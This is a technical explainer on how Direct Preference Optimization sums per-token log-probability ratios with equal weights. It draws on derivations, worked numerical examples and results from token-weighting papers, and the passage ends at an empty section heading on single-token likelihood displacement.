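# Equal token weights in preference learning: when summing per-token log-probability ratios goes wrong

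## What does it mean to add up token scores with equal weight?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Someone picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the picked answer relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict human judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO drops the reward model and computes an answer's score from the language model's own probabilities.

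People judge a whole answer, but the model assigns a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word. DPO scores the answer by adding up the tokens' log-probability ratios, each with a weight of one, however much or little that token had to do with the judgement.

### From tokens to a response

The pieces are tokens, the units of text that a language model predicts one at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these conditional probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

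$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model, $|y|$ for the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$. A response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. Its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11, or about −2.41. The equal coefficients in this sum follow from the chain rule of probability, so they are correct at this stage.

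Equal weights are also older than DPO. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the training rules of many methods in a common form and find the same coefficient of one on every token in pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Equal weights are fairly natural for imitation, since each token of the example is something to copy, but preference data have a different structure.

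### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winner and loser). The dialogue data in the original DPO experiments contain 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a label for the one that a person preferred. Other datasets use a model as the annotator. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, trained one of their models on UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 graded four responses to each prompt. The response with the highest grade became $y_w$, and a random pick from the other three became $y_l$. In both cases the label is one bit that records which response won, and nobody marks the words that decided it.

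To learn from such bits, DPO needs a rule that connects scores to choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The model assigns each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second at

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

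Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 gives 0.90. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this.

### The DPO loss

RLHF trains the model to maximise the expected score of its responses minus a KL penalty. The penalty is proportional to the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, a frozen copy usually made just before preference training. The coefficient β scales the penalty, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference.

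This problem has a known solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then divides by a normalising constant $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around to express the score through the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is out of reach in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the two responses in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference. Putting the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the ideal one gives the DPO loss, an average over the pairs in the dataset:

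$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l),\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The KL constraint enters the loss implicitly through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, and the loss has no separate KL term. The implicit reward of a response, $s_\theta$, subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The margin $m$ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Training lowers $-\log\sigma(m)$, which widens the margin.

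Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so is its implicit reward. Written with its usually invisible coefficients, the margin is

$$m=\beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}1\cdot\ell^{\,w}_t-\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}1\cdot\ell^{\,l}_t\right),\qquad \ell_t=\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model under training gives token $t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens, and $q_t$ is the reference model's probability for the same token. The log-ratio of a token, $\ell_t$, is positive where the trained model gives the token more probability than the reference model does, and negative where it gives less. A token weight is the number that multiplies this log-ratio, and the total weight of a response is the sum of its token weights. Huang and colleagues write the loss in this token-level form and point out that every token has a weight of 1. Under standard DPO, the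 total weight of a response therefore equals its length in tokens. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same unweighted sum from a different starting point, with rewards for single tokens.

### A worked example

Take β = 0.1 and two responses of three tokens each.

| Token | Log-ratio | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, first | +0.4 | +0.04 |
| Chosen, second | 0 | 0 |
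| Chosen, third | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Rejected, first | +0.1 | −0.01 |
| Rejected, second | −0.6 | +0.06 |
| Rejected, third | 0 | 0 |

The log-ratios for the chosen response add up to 0.3, which gives an implicit reward of 0.03. Those for the rejected response add up to −0.5, which gives an implicit reward of −0.05. The margin is 0.08, the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response is about 0.52, and the loss is about 0.654. A model that still matches its reference has log-ratios of zero everywhere, a predicted probability of exactly 0.5 and a loss of 0.693, so the model in the example has learned a little about this pair.

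If the second rejected token is given half its weight, its log-ratio of −0.6 enters the sum as −0.3. The rejected response's implicit reward becomes −0.02, and the margin shrinks to 0.05. The predicted preference falls to about 0.512, and the loss rises to about 0.668. The model's token probabilities haven't changed, but it now looks slightly worse at ranking this pair because half of one token's log-ratio no longer counts. The total weight of the rejected response has also dropped, from 3 to 2.5.

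Real pairs are much longer. Huang and colleagues found that chosen responses in the UltraFeedback data average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235, so a typical margin is computed from about 500 log-ratios. The value of β also varies widely. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, while Huang and colleagues used 0.005. A predicted preference of 0.9 requires a margin of 2.2, which means the two sums of log-ratios must differ by 22 when β is 0.1 and by about 440 when β is 0.005.

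### Equal coefficients, unequal contributions

Papers on token weighting commonly open with the criticism that DPO "treats all tokens in responses equally", as the abstract of Huang and colleagues puts it. This could mean that every token's log-ratio has the same coefficient, which is true because DPO sets them all to one by construction. It could also mean that every token contributes the same amount to the score, which is false because the log-ratios differ in size. In the table above, the second rejected token supplies 0.06 of a margin of 0.08, while two other tokens supply nothing.

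Trained models show the same unevenness. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. When they computed β times the log-ratio for each token, the tokens in both errors stood out and the rest kept roughly their old values. So a model trained only on whole-response labels can do some credit assignment, meaning it can partly identify which tokens are responsible for the judgement. It is hard to tell how much, because the evidence is a handful of examples inspected by eye, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study.

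What DPO does equalise is the training signal. Differentiating the loss on one pair with respect to the log-probability of a single token gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\begin{cases}-\beta\,\sigma(-m) & \text{for every token of the chosen response}\\ +\beta\,\sigma(-m) & \text{for every token of the rejected response}\end{cases}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$. In the example, $\sigma(-0.08)$ is 0.48, so gradient descent pushes each of the three chosen log-probabilities up and each of the three rejected ones down, all with strength 0.048. The rejected token whose log-ratio is already −0.6 gets the same push as the one that has not moved. With its weight halved, that token's push falls to 0.024, and the push on each of the other five rises slightly, to 0.049, because the margin is smaller.

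Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen response is "Canberra is the capital", and the rejected one is "Sydney is the capital". The preference depends on the city, but DPO pushes down "is", "the" and "capital" after "Sydney" exactly as hard as it pushes down "Sydney", and pushes the same three words up after "Canberra". If the two responses had begun with the same words, those tokens would have cancelled, because an identical token after identical text has the same log-ratio in both sums. Once the responses differ, every later token has a different context, so nothing cancels exactly.

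DPO gives different pairs different weights. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is about 0.88 when the model ranks a pair wrongly by a margin of 2, and about 0.12 when it ranks the pair correctly by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this factor can make the model degenerate. Within a response, however, the coefficient is the same for every token, which Wang and colleagues trace to DPO starting from whole responses.

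Equal pushes on log-probabilities change the model by different amounts. A language model computes a raw output score for each candidate token and converts these scores into probabilities. The log-probability of a token with probability $p$ changes with its own raw score at a rate of $1-p$, which is 0.01 for a token at 0.99 and 0.8 for a token at 0.2. The push therefore has little effect on the raw scores of tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty, such as the second half of a long word. This somewhat weakens the complaint about equal treatment, but the effect depends on how predictable a token is, and a predictable token can still be the one that readers object to.

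### Three evaluations with a model as judge

Most experiments on token weights report results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard or MT-Bench, all of which use a language model to judge complete responses. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often the judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline, which is GPT-4-1106-preview in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. Arena-Hard also measures a win rate, but against an older version of GPT-4. In MT-Bench, the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's.

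Judges of this kind tend to favour long answers, so a model can raise its raw win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the usual remedy, the length-controlled win rate. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers, then averages the predictions after correcting for length. The correction raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

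Scores on the three benchmarks can move in different directions. When Huang and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.6 to 49.0 per cent and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 37.6 to 54.0 per cent, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.78 to 6.73.

In the original DPO study, Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements against those of human raters. Both compared summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a model trained by PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters in 67 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on its instructions, and the raters agreed with one another in 65 per cent. The DPO model's win rate was 47 per cent when GPT-4 was asked only which summary covered the important points better, 54 per cent when it was also asked to consider conciseness,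 and 58 per cent with the human raters. A gap of a few points between two training methods may therefore depend on the wording of the judge's instructions.

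## When is the equal-weight sum the right one?

The coefficient of one on each token's log-ratio comes from the chain rule of probability and DPO's derivation, not from an estimate of how much each token matters. That derivation gives one reward to the whole response. It is less obvious that summing log-ratios recovers the reward when it belongs to individual tokens, but *From r to Q* proves that it does, under conditions that ordinary preference data mostly meet.

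### From token rewards to log-ratios

Rafailov and colleagues treat writing as a sequence of choices. At each step the model has the prompt and the text so far, picks one token, and appends it. Each token earns a reward $r_t$, which may depend on everything before it and may well be zero. People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the score of a response is the sum of its token rewards:

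$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} r_t^{\,w}-\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} r_t^{\,l}\right)$$

As in RLHF, the aim is a high total reward minus a KL penalty, and the penalty applies at every token with the same β. The best choice of token depends on its own reward and on what can come after it. Let $V_t$ be the value of the text before token $t$, meaning the future reward, net of the penalty, that the best model can expect from that point on. It satisfies

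$$V_t=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x,y_{<t})\,e^{(r_t(a)+V_{t+1}(a))/\beta}$$

where $a$ runs over the vocabulary. This is a kind of average over the tokens that the reference model might write next, with extra emphasis on the good ones. After the final token no reward can follow, so the value there is zero.

The best model multiplies the reference probability of each token by $e^{(r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t)/\beta}$, which mirrors the formula for whole responses. Taking logarithms gives the central identity:

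$$\beta\,\ell_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Now add this up over the response. $V_2$ enters with a plus sign at the first token and a minus sign at the second, $V_3$ with a plus sign at the second and a minus sign at the third, and so on to the end. Every intermediate value cancels:

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\ell_t=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}r_t-V_1$$

Besides the total reward, the sum contains only $V_1$, the value of the bare prompt. This equals the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the original derivation. It is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the margin, which then equals the difference in total reward. The other value terms cancel within the sum only when the coefficients are equal; otherwise some of them remain.

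The earlier question about Australia's capital illustrates the identity with β = 1. The reference model begins with "Canberra" or "Sydney" with probability 0.5 each, and each beginning has only one possible completion. The reward is 1 for the correct response and 0 for the wrong one, given only at the marker that ends the response. The value of the prompt is $\log(0.5e+0.5)$, or 0.62.

| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | β × log-ratio |
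|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0 | 0.62 | 1 | +0.38 |
| "is", "the", "capital" (each) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| End marker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sydney" | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.62 |
| "is", "the", "capital" (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End marker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, and their difference is exactly 1. The coefficients are all equal, but the three words after the city contribute nothing because the outcome is already settled.

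### What a log-ratio measures

In the table, the end marker of the correct response earns the entire reward but has a log-ratio of zero, so the log-ratio is a poor guide to which token earns the reward. It measures what reinforcement learning calls an advantage, which is how much a choice improves the prospects for reward compared with just before it. The city gets the credit because choosing it changes which outcomes are still possible.

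Moving the reward of 1 from the end marker to the word "Canberra" would leave every number in the last column the same. This is potential-based shaping, which goes back to work by Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999. The method assigns an arbitrary number Φ to every unfinished text and zero to finished texts, then adds $\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t$ to each token's reward. In the example, Φ is 1 for every unfinished text that begins with "Canberra" and 0 elsewhere. The additions cancel along the response just as the values did, so the best model does not change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the preference probabilities don't change either, if both responses start from the same prompt and are complete.

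Preference labels can't show which token earned the reward, because infinitely many assignments of token rewards predict the same labels and lead to the same best model.

In DPO's derivation, token rewards can have any size and most can be zero, so the equal-weight sum doesn't assume that every token contributes equally to the quality of the response. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the common objection that it does, and calls the sum a "uniform aggregation". The derivation also doesn't restrict how people form their overall judgement. The reward of the end marker may depend on the entire text before it, so that one token can hold the full score of the response. The formula therefore still fits a reader who cares about a single wrong word, or about the average quality of the sentences. The objection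 has more force as a claim about learning than as a claim about what people value, because a finite set of labels may leave the model with poor estimates of the log-ratios.

If both responses begin with "The capital of Australia is" and diverge at the city, the shared words also cancel, in both the margin and the gradient. They act like an extension of the prompt, and the value of the text up to that point replaces $V_1$. DPO therefore can't learn from this pair that the shared opening was bad.

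### Credit assignment in trained models

The identity holds for the optimal model, and a trained model may differ from it. In the job-offer summary that Rafailov and colleagues altered, the false salary did not stop their model from flagging the false job title that came after it. In two other pairs, the model flagged "busted knee" in a summary of a runner's post about shin splints and "iPhone" in a summary of a question about buying a camera. It ranked all three pairs correctly.

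If the log-probabilities of a DPO model already include the value of what can follow, searching for responses with a high total log-probability should find better ones. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step instead of one. On 256 held-out posts, this raised the win rate against the preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. The gain fits the theory, but we can learn little from it about the credit that any single token received.

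The credit DPO assigns to tokens can also be badly wrong. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten open models to turn questions into SQL, the language of database queries. When the training data contained only the queries, DPO lowered the accuracy of six of the ten. In one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0 to 19.6 per cent. The average implicit reward of the model's own outputs kept rising after their accuracy had started to fall. In one broken query, an incorrect token had an exceptionally high log-ratio even though it never appeared in the training data.

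When Liu and colleagues added written-out reasoning to the data, DPO improved all ten models, and the share of broken queries from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 7.6 to 5.1 per cent. DPO used the same equal-weight sum with and without the reasoning, so the weights alone can't explain the failure without it. The data had a large effect on whether the log-ratios were meaningful.

Jiang and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, using a method of their own called DPO-BMC. It changes two things. First, GPT-4 edits the rejected response, with the chosen one as a guide, to produce a new chosen response that differs from the rejected one mainly where something was wrong. Second, the tokens that differ between the two get a higher weight:

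$$w_t=1+\min\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\ \delta\right)$$

All other tokens keep a weight of 1. The cap δ worked best at about 3, which gives differing tokens weights between 2 and 4, with the highest weights on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. For the rejected response, the rule relies on the model's observed tendency to give the first token of a wrong passage a low probability and the following tokens a much higher one, since they fit the error that has already begun. The formula therefore penalises the start of an error most.

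Jiang and colleagues plotted the log-ratios under ordinary DPO and DPO-BMC for one pair, about sorting five numbers in descending order. DPO's values were nearly uniform, apart from low ones on some wrong tokens such as "13". DPO-BMC had higher values on "descending order" and penalized the errors more clearly. DPO looks much worse here than in *From r to Q*, which also relied on an example.

On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, DPO gave the preferred response the higher implicit reward 72.19 per cent of the time, compared with 73.60 per cent for DPO-BMC. The average margin was 0.54 for DPO and 0.74 for DPO-BMC. Jiang and colleagues scored both models with the equal-weight sum, so even DPO-BMC, which was trained with unequal weights, ranked responses well without them. The 1.4-point gain in accuracy is small, and the larger margin is harder to interpret because a model can widen its margins by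 moving further from the reference model without ranking more pairs correctly.

Much of the benefit in the downstream tests comes from the edited data. Jiang and colleagues tested each change separately, using Llama-2-7B for question answering and mathematics and Llama-3-8B for AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Question answering (accuracy, %) | Mathematics (accuracy, %) | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled win rate, %) |
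|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| Token weights only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Edited pairs only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| Both | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, training on edited pairs with equal weights gained 4.6 points over DPO, while training on the original pairs with token weights gained 1.7. One plausible reason is that editing removes irrelevant differences from the pairs, so they never enter the sum. The result is fairly good evidence for using equal weights on well-matched pairs.

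### Summed rewards before language models

The idea that people compare total rewards predates DPO and comes from work on simulated robots and games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short segments of an agent's behaviour, and fitted a reward function whose sum over each segment predicted their choices. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) introduces this rule as an intuition about how people might judge.

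Segments of behaviour are a harder case than responses. They usually begin in different situations, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledge makes the comparisons harder to interpret. They also stop before the task is over. A robot that is one step from the goal when the clip ends may have received no reward yet, but a viewer will probably prefer it to one that is walking in circles.

Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people judge behaviour by regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best that was possible. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), they found that differences in regret predict people's choices between segments better than differences in summed reward do. For complete responses to one prompt, regret and summed reward give the same ranking, because the best achievable total is the same for both responses,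 so the one with less regret has more total reward. The finding is therefore a problem for summing rewards over segments, but not for DPO's usual setting, which compares complete responses.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, doubted that people judge behaviour by an unweighted sum, since research on human memory suggests that a few remarkable moments dominate an evaluation. Their model takes a segment of 100 time steps and outputs a reward $\hat r_t$ and an importance weight $w_t$ for each step. The reward depends on the steps so far, while the weight depends on the whole segment, including later steps. The weights come from an attention layer and add up to 1, so the segment's score, $\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$, is a weighted average.

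The researchers themselves labelled between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. On four tasks in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze, agents trained on the Preference Transformer's rewards scored 49.4 on average, compared with 24.3 for a reward that used the history but had equal weights and 20.2 for one that used only the current step. In the plots, the weights peaked at moments such as the turn towards the goal or the robot flipping over.

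It is unclear how much of this comes from the weights, because Kim and colleagues didn't test the model without them, and the equal-weight baseline with history also used a different kind of neural network. In a further experiment, they replaced the human labels with labels from a script that added up the benchmark's own rewards with equal weights, so the equal-weight assumption was true by construction. The Preference Transformer still led on the mazes, with 50.0 against 39.0 and 26.3. At least part of its advantage must therefore have another source, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it makes better use of the history. The agents also trained on $\hat r_t$ alone, so the weights could help only by improving the fit to the labels.

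For text, the challenge gives little reason to reject the summed score, because a token's reward can already depend on all the text before it, and the end marker's reward can be any score that depends on the whole response, including a weighted average. The hope that a model with explicit weights might learn from fewer comparisons still applies to text.

### Is feedback on whole responses harder to learn from?

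Even if the sum is correct, one label per pair seems a thin signal for several hundred tokens. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare it with feedback on each step. They ask how much data a learner needs when it sees only the total reward of a sequence, and prove that the answer is no worse than with step-by-step rewards, up to factors that are polynomial in the number of steps. Their first theorem fits a reward function to the totals and bounds the resulting error in the estimated performance of any model:

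$$\text{error}\ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of sequences in the data, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions (which must include the true one), and δ the permitted probability of failure. The important quantity is the coverage $C$, the largest ratio between how often the new model makes a choice in a given situation and how often the data contain that choice in that situation. Earlier analyses needed the same ratio for complete sequences, which can be exponentially larger. Because of the polynomial factor, doubling $H$ still requires eight times as many sequences to keep the bound constant.

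The proof has to rule out errors that cancel in the total, such as a learned reward that is too high in the first half of a sequence and too low in the second. If many sequences pass through the same situation halfway, the data combine each first half with many different second halves, and the errors can't cancel in every combination. The argument works well in robotics because a robot reaches the same spot by many routes.

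In text generation, each state is the entire text so far, so only one route leads to it. Jia and colleagues note that the coverage measure for single choices then essentially reduces to the one for complete sequences. If a new model makes each token of a 250-token response 10 per cent more likely than it was under the model that produced the data, the whole response becomes about 22 billion times as likely. Their bound for DPO also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and they attribute this growth to the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that any gap between step-by-step and whole-outcome feedback probably comes from the algorithms. Their theorems support this conclusion for environments where different routes can lead to the same state, but don't settle whether it holds for DPO on ordinary text.

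Another of their results, which does apply to text, is that replacing the true reward at each step with an advantage doesn't change the best model, whereas replacing it with the expected future reward after a choice sometimes does. The log-ratios of an ideal DPO model are advantages, so in principle they would make sound token-level feedback.

### Conditions for an exact sum

The margin equals the difference in people's total reward when four conditions hold.

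- **Preferences:** People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a score for each response. Any such score is a sum of token rewards, so the Bradley–Terry model is the demanding part. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.
- **Start and end:** Both responses answer the same prompt and run to their natural end. If a length limit cuts one off mid-sentence, the value at that point isn't zero, and it remains in the margin.
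- **Objective:** The KL penalty has the same β at every token, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount on later rewards, neighbouring value terms would no longer cancel.
- **Optimum:** The model has reached the best solution for people's actual reward.

Datasets and training recipes can come close to meeting the conditions on the responses and the objective, but the optimum is much harder to reach. Every model is optimal for some reward, namely the one that gives each token β times the model's own log-ratio. A partly trained model therefore satisfies the identity too, but for a reward that may differ from what people want. Training would close that gap if the comparisons were unlimited and varied. When the set of pairs is finite, many patterns of log-ratios fit the labels about equally well, and the algebra doesn't determine which one gradient descent will find.

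## What does equal weighting cost when few tokens decide?

Preference labels don't show which tokens matter, so a model has to learn this from a finite set of pairs. Equal weights make this harder when only a handful of tokens out of several hundred decide the preference.

### Signal and noise in a long sum

Suppose a pair of responses has 300 tokens in total, and five of them decide which response people prefer. Each log-ratio takes the sign with which it enters the margin, so positive values favour the chosen response. The log-ratios average +0.5 on the five decisive tokens and zero on the other 295, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The coefficient β multiplies both signal and noise, so it cancels out of their ratio.

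The signals add up to 2.5 whether or not the sum includes the other tokens. The noise grows with the square root of the number of terms:

$$\text{all 300 tokens: }\ \frac{5\times 0.5}{0.2\sqrt{300}}=\frac{2.5}{3.46}\approx 0.72\qquad\qquad \text{the five alone: }\ \frac{5\times 0.5}{0.2\sqrt{5}}=\frac{2.5}{0.447}\approx 5.6$$

If the noise is normally distributed, the full sum ranks the pair correctly about 76 per cent of the time, and the sum over the five tokens is almost never wrong. But the five-token result assumes someone knows which five to pick. The table also covers selection rules that miss three of them.

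| Tokens in the sum | Decisive ones among them | Signal | Noise | Ratio | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.46 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 5.6 | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 99% |
| 48 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 69% |

A rule that picks five tokens, three of them wrong, loses more than half of the ratio but still does better than the full sum. If the rule also picks too many tokens, its advantage disappears at 48 tokens, and beyond that equal weights do better.

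The ratio understates the harm from a bad selection. A token with a weight of zero gets no gradient from the pair, so when the rule finds only two of the five decisive tokens, the model learns nothing about the other three. More data won't help if the rule misses the same kind of token every time. A softer rule gives a weight of 3 to its five picks and 1 to every other token. Its ratio is 2.0 when all five picks are right and 1.2 when two are. It gains less than a hard selection, but all five decisive tokens still get a gradient.

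This illustration draws log-ratios at random, whereas real ones start at zero and change during training. A word like "the" appears about equally often in chosen and rejected responses, so the upward and downward updates to its log-ratio should largely cancel over many pairs, while updates to decisive tokens accumulate. Dilution therefore probably affects how many pairs the model needs more than what it can eventually learn.

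Incidental tokens can also stop the learning early. If β = 0.1 and training has moved all 300 log-ratios by 0.1 in the right direction, the margin is 3, and the factor σ(−m), which scales every update, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. The model predicts the label with 95 per cent confidence, but the five decisive tokens supply only 0.05 of the margin of 3, and the probability of each has changed by only about a tenth. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same fading in a real training run, where easy pairs stop contributing to the update as their margins grow.

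### Correct steps in a rejected answer

A shop has 12 boxes of 15 pens, and 30 of the pens are broken. How many work? The chosen response reads "The broken pens would fill two boxes, which leaves 10 × 15 = 150." The rejected one reads "12 × 15 = 180, and 180 − 30 = 160." Only the last number in the rejected response is wrong.

For a model that still matches its reference and β = 0.1, DPO pushes down the log-probability of each of these tokens with a strength of 0.05. In the raw scores, this becomes a downward push of $0.05(1-p)$ on a token with probability $p$, while every other candidate gets an upward push of 0.05 times that candidate's probability. With invented probabilities, and each number counted as one token:

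| Position | Candidate | Probability | Push on its raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "12 × 15 =" | 180 (in the response) | 0.95 | −0.0025 |
| | 170 | 0.03 | +0.0015 |
| After "180 − 30 =" | 160 (in the response) | 0.30 | −0.035 |
| | 150 | 0.60 | +0.030 |

At the wrong step, most of the lost probability goes to 150, as it should. At the correct step, every alternative to 180 is wrong, so lowering its probability can only make errors more likely. The push there is fourteen times weaker because the probability of 180 is close to 1, but it grows as that probability falls. At a probability of 0.5, the push would be −0.025, ten times its current size.

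The chosen response here takes another route. If it had also multiplied 12 by 15, its upward push would have offset much of the damage, because similar text in similar contexts depends on the same parameters. Other pairs in the dataset may contain the multiplication on the chosen side, so the net effect has to be measured. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) starts from an arithmetic example of this kind, and its results suggest that a lighter penalty on rejected tokens helps when β is very small. The models that began to write broken SQL after DPO may be another case, since a wrong query is still mostly correct SQL, but that experiment didn't isolate the cause.

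Changing the data can avoid the problem without token weights. Step-DPO, a method for mathematical reasoning, finds the first wrong step in a solution and contrasts a correct and an incorrect continuation of the correct steps before it. The shared steps then cancel from the margin. However, a person or a strong model has to locate the error.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO can also lower the probability of the response it is supposed to promote. In the run described in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 dialogue pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3. That of the rejected responses fell much further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6 and the loss went down as intended.

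Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Arka Pal and colleagues had reported it earlier that year in *Smaug*. According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), Pal and colleagues saw the chosen response lose probability during DPO when the two responses in each pair differed by only a few edits.

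Yuan and colleagues trace the effect to a single gradient step. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and $g_l$ the same for the rejected response. DPO moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, so to first order

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

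where $C$ is a positive number that combines the step size, β and σ(−m). The difference between the two changes is $C\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the margin always grows or stays put. The chosen response becomes less likely whenever the inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. Suppose that the squared norms are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and that the inner product is 5. In units of $C$, the chosen log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient often is the larger one, which is the case where both can fall. With the sizes reversed, both responses can become more likely, which is bad news if the rejected one is unsafe.

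Both $g_w$ and $g_l$ are sums of token gradients with equal weights, so their inner product adds up the overlap between every token of one response and every token of the other. In simplified settings, Yuan and colleagues prove that this inner product rises as the responses share more tokens, and that it can be large and positive even where the overlap between individual tokens is small or negative. Putting less weight on the shared material should then reduce the entanglement, and one of their two proposed remedies is a sparse mask over tokens.

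### Displacement with a single token

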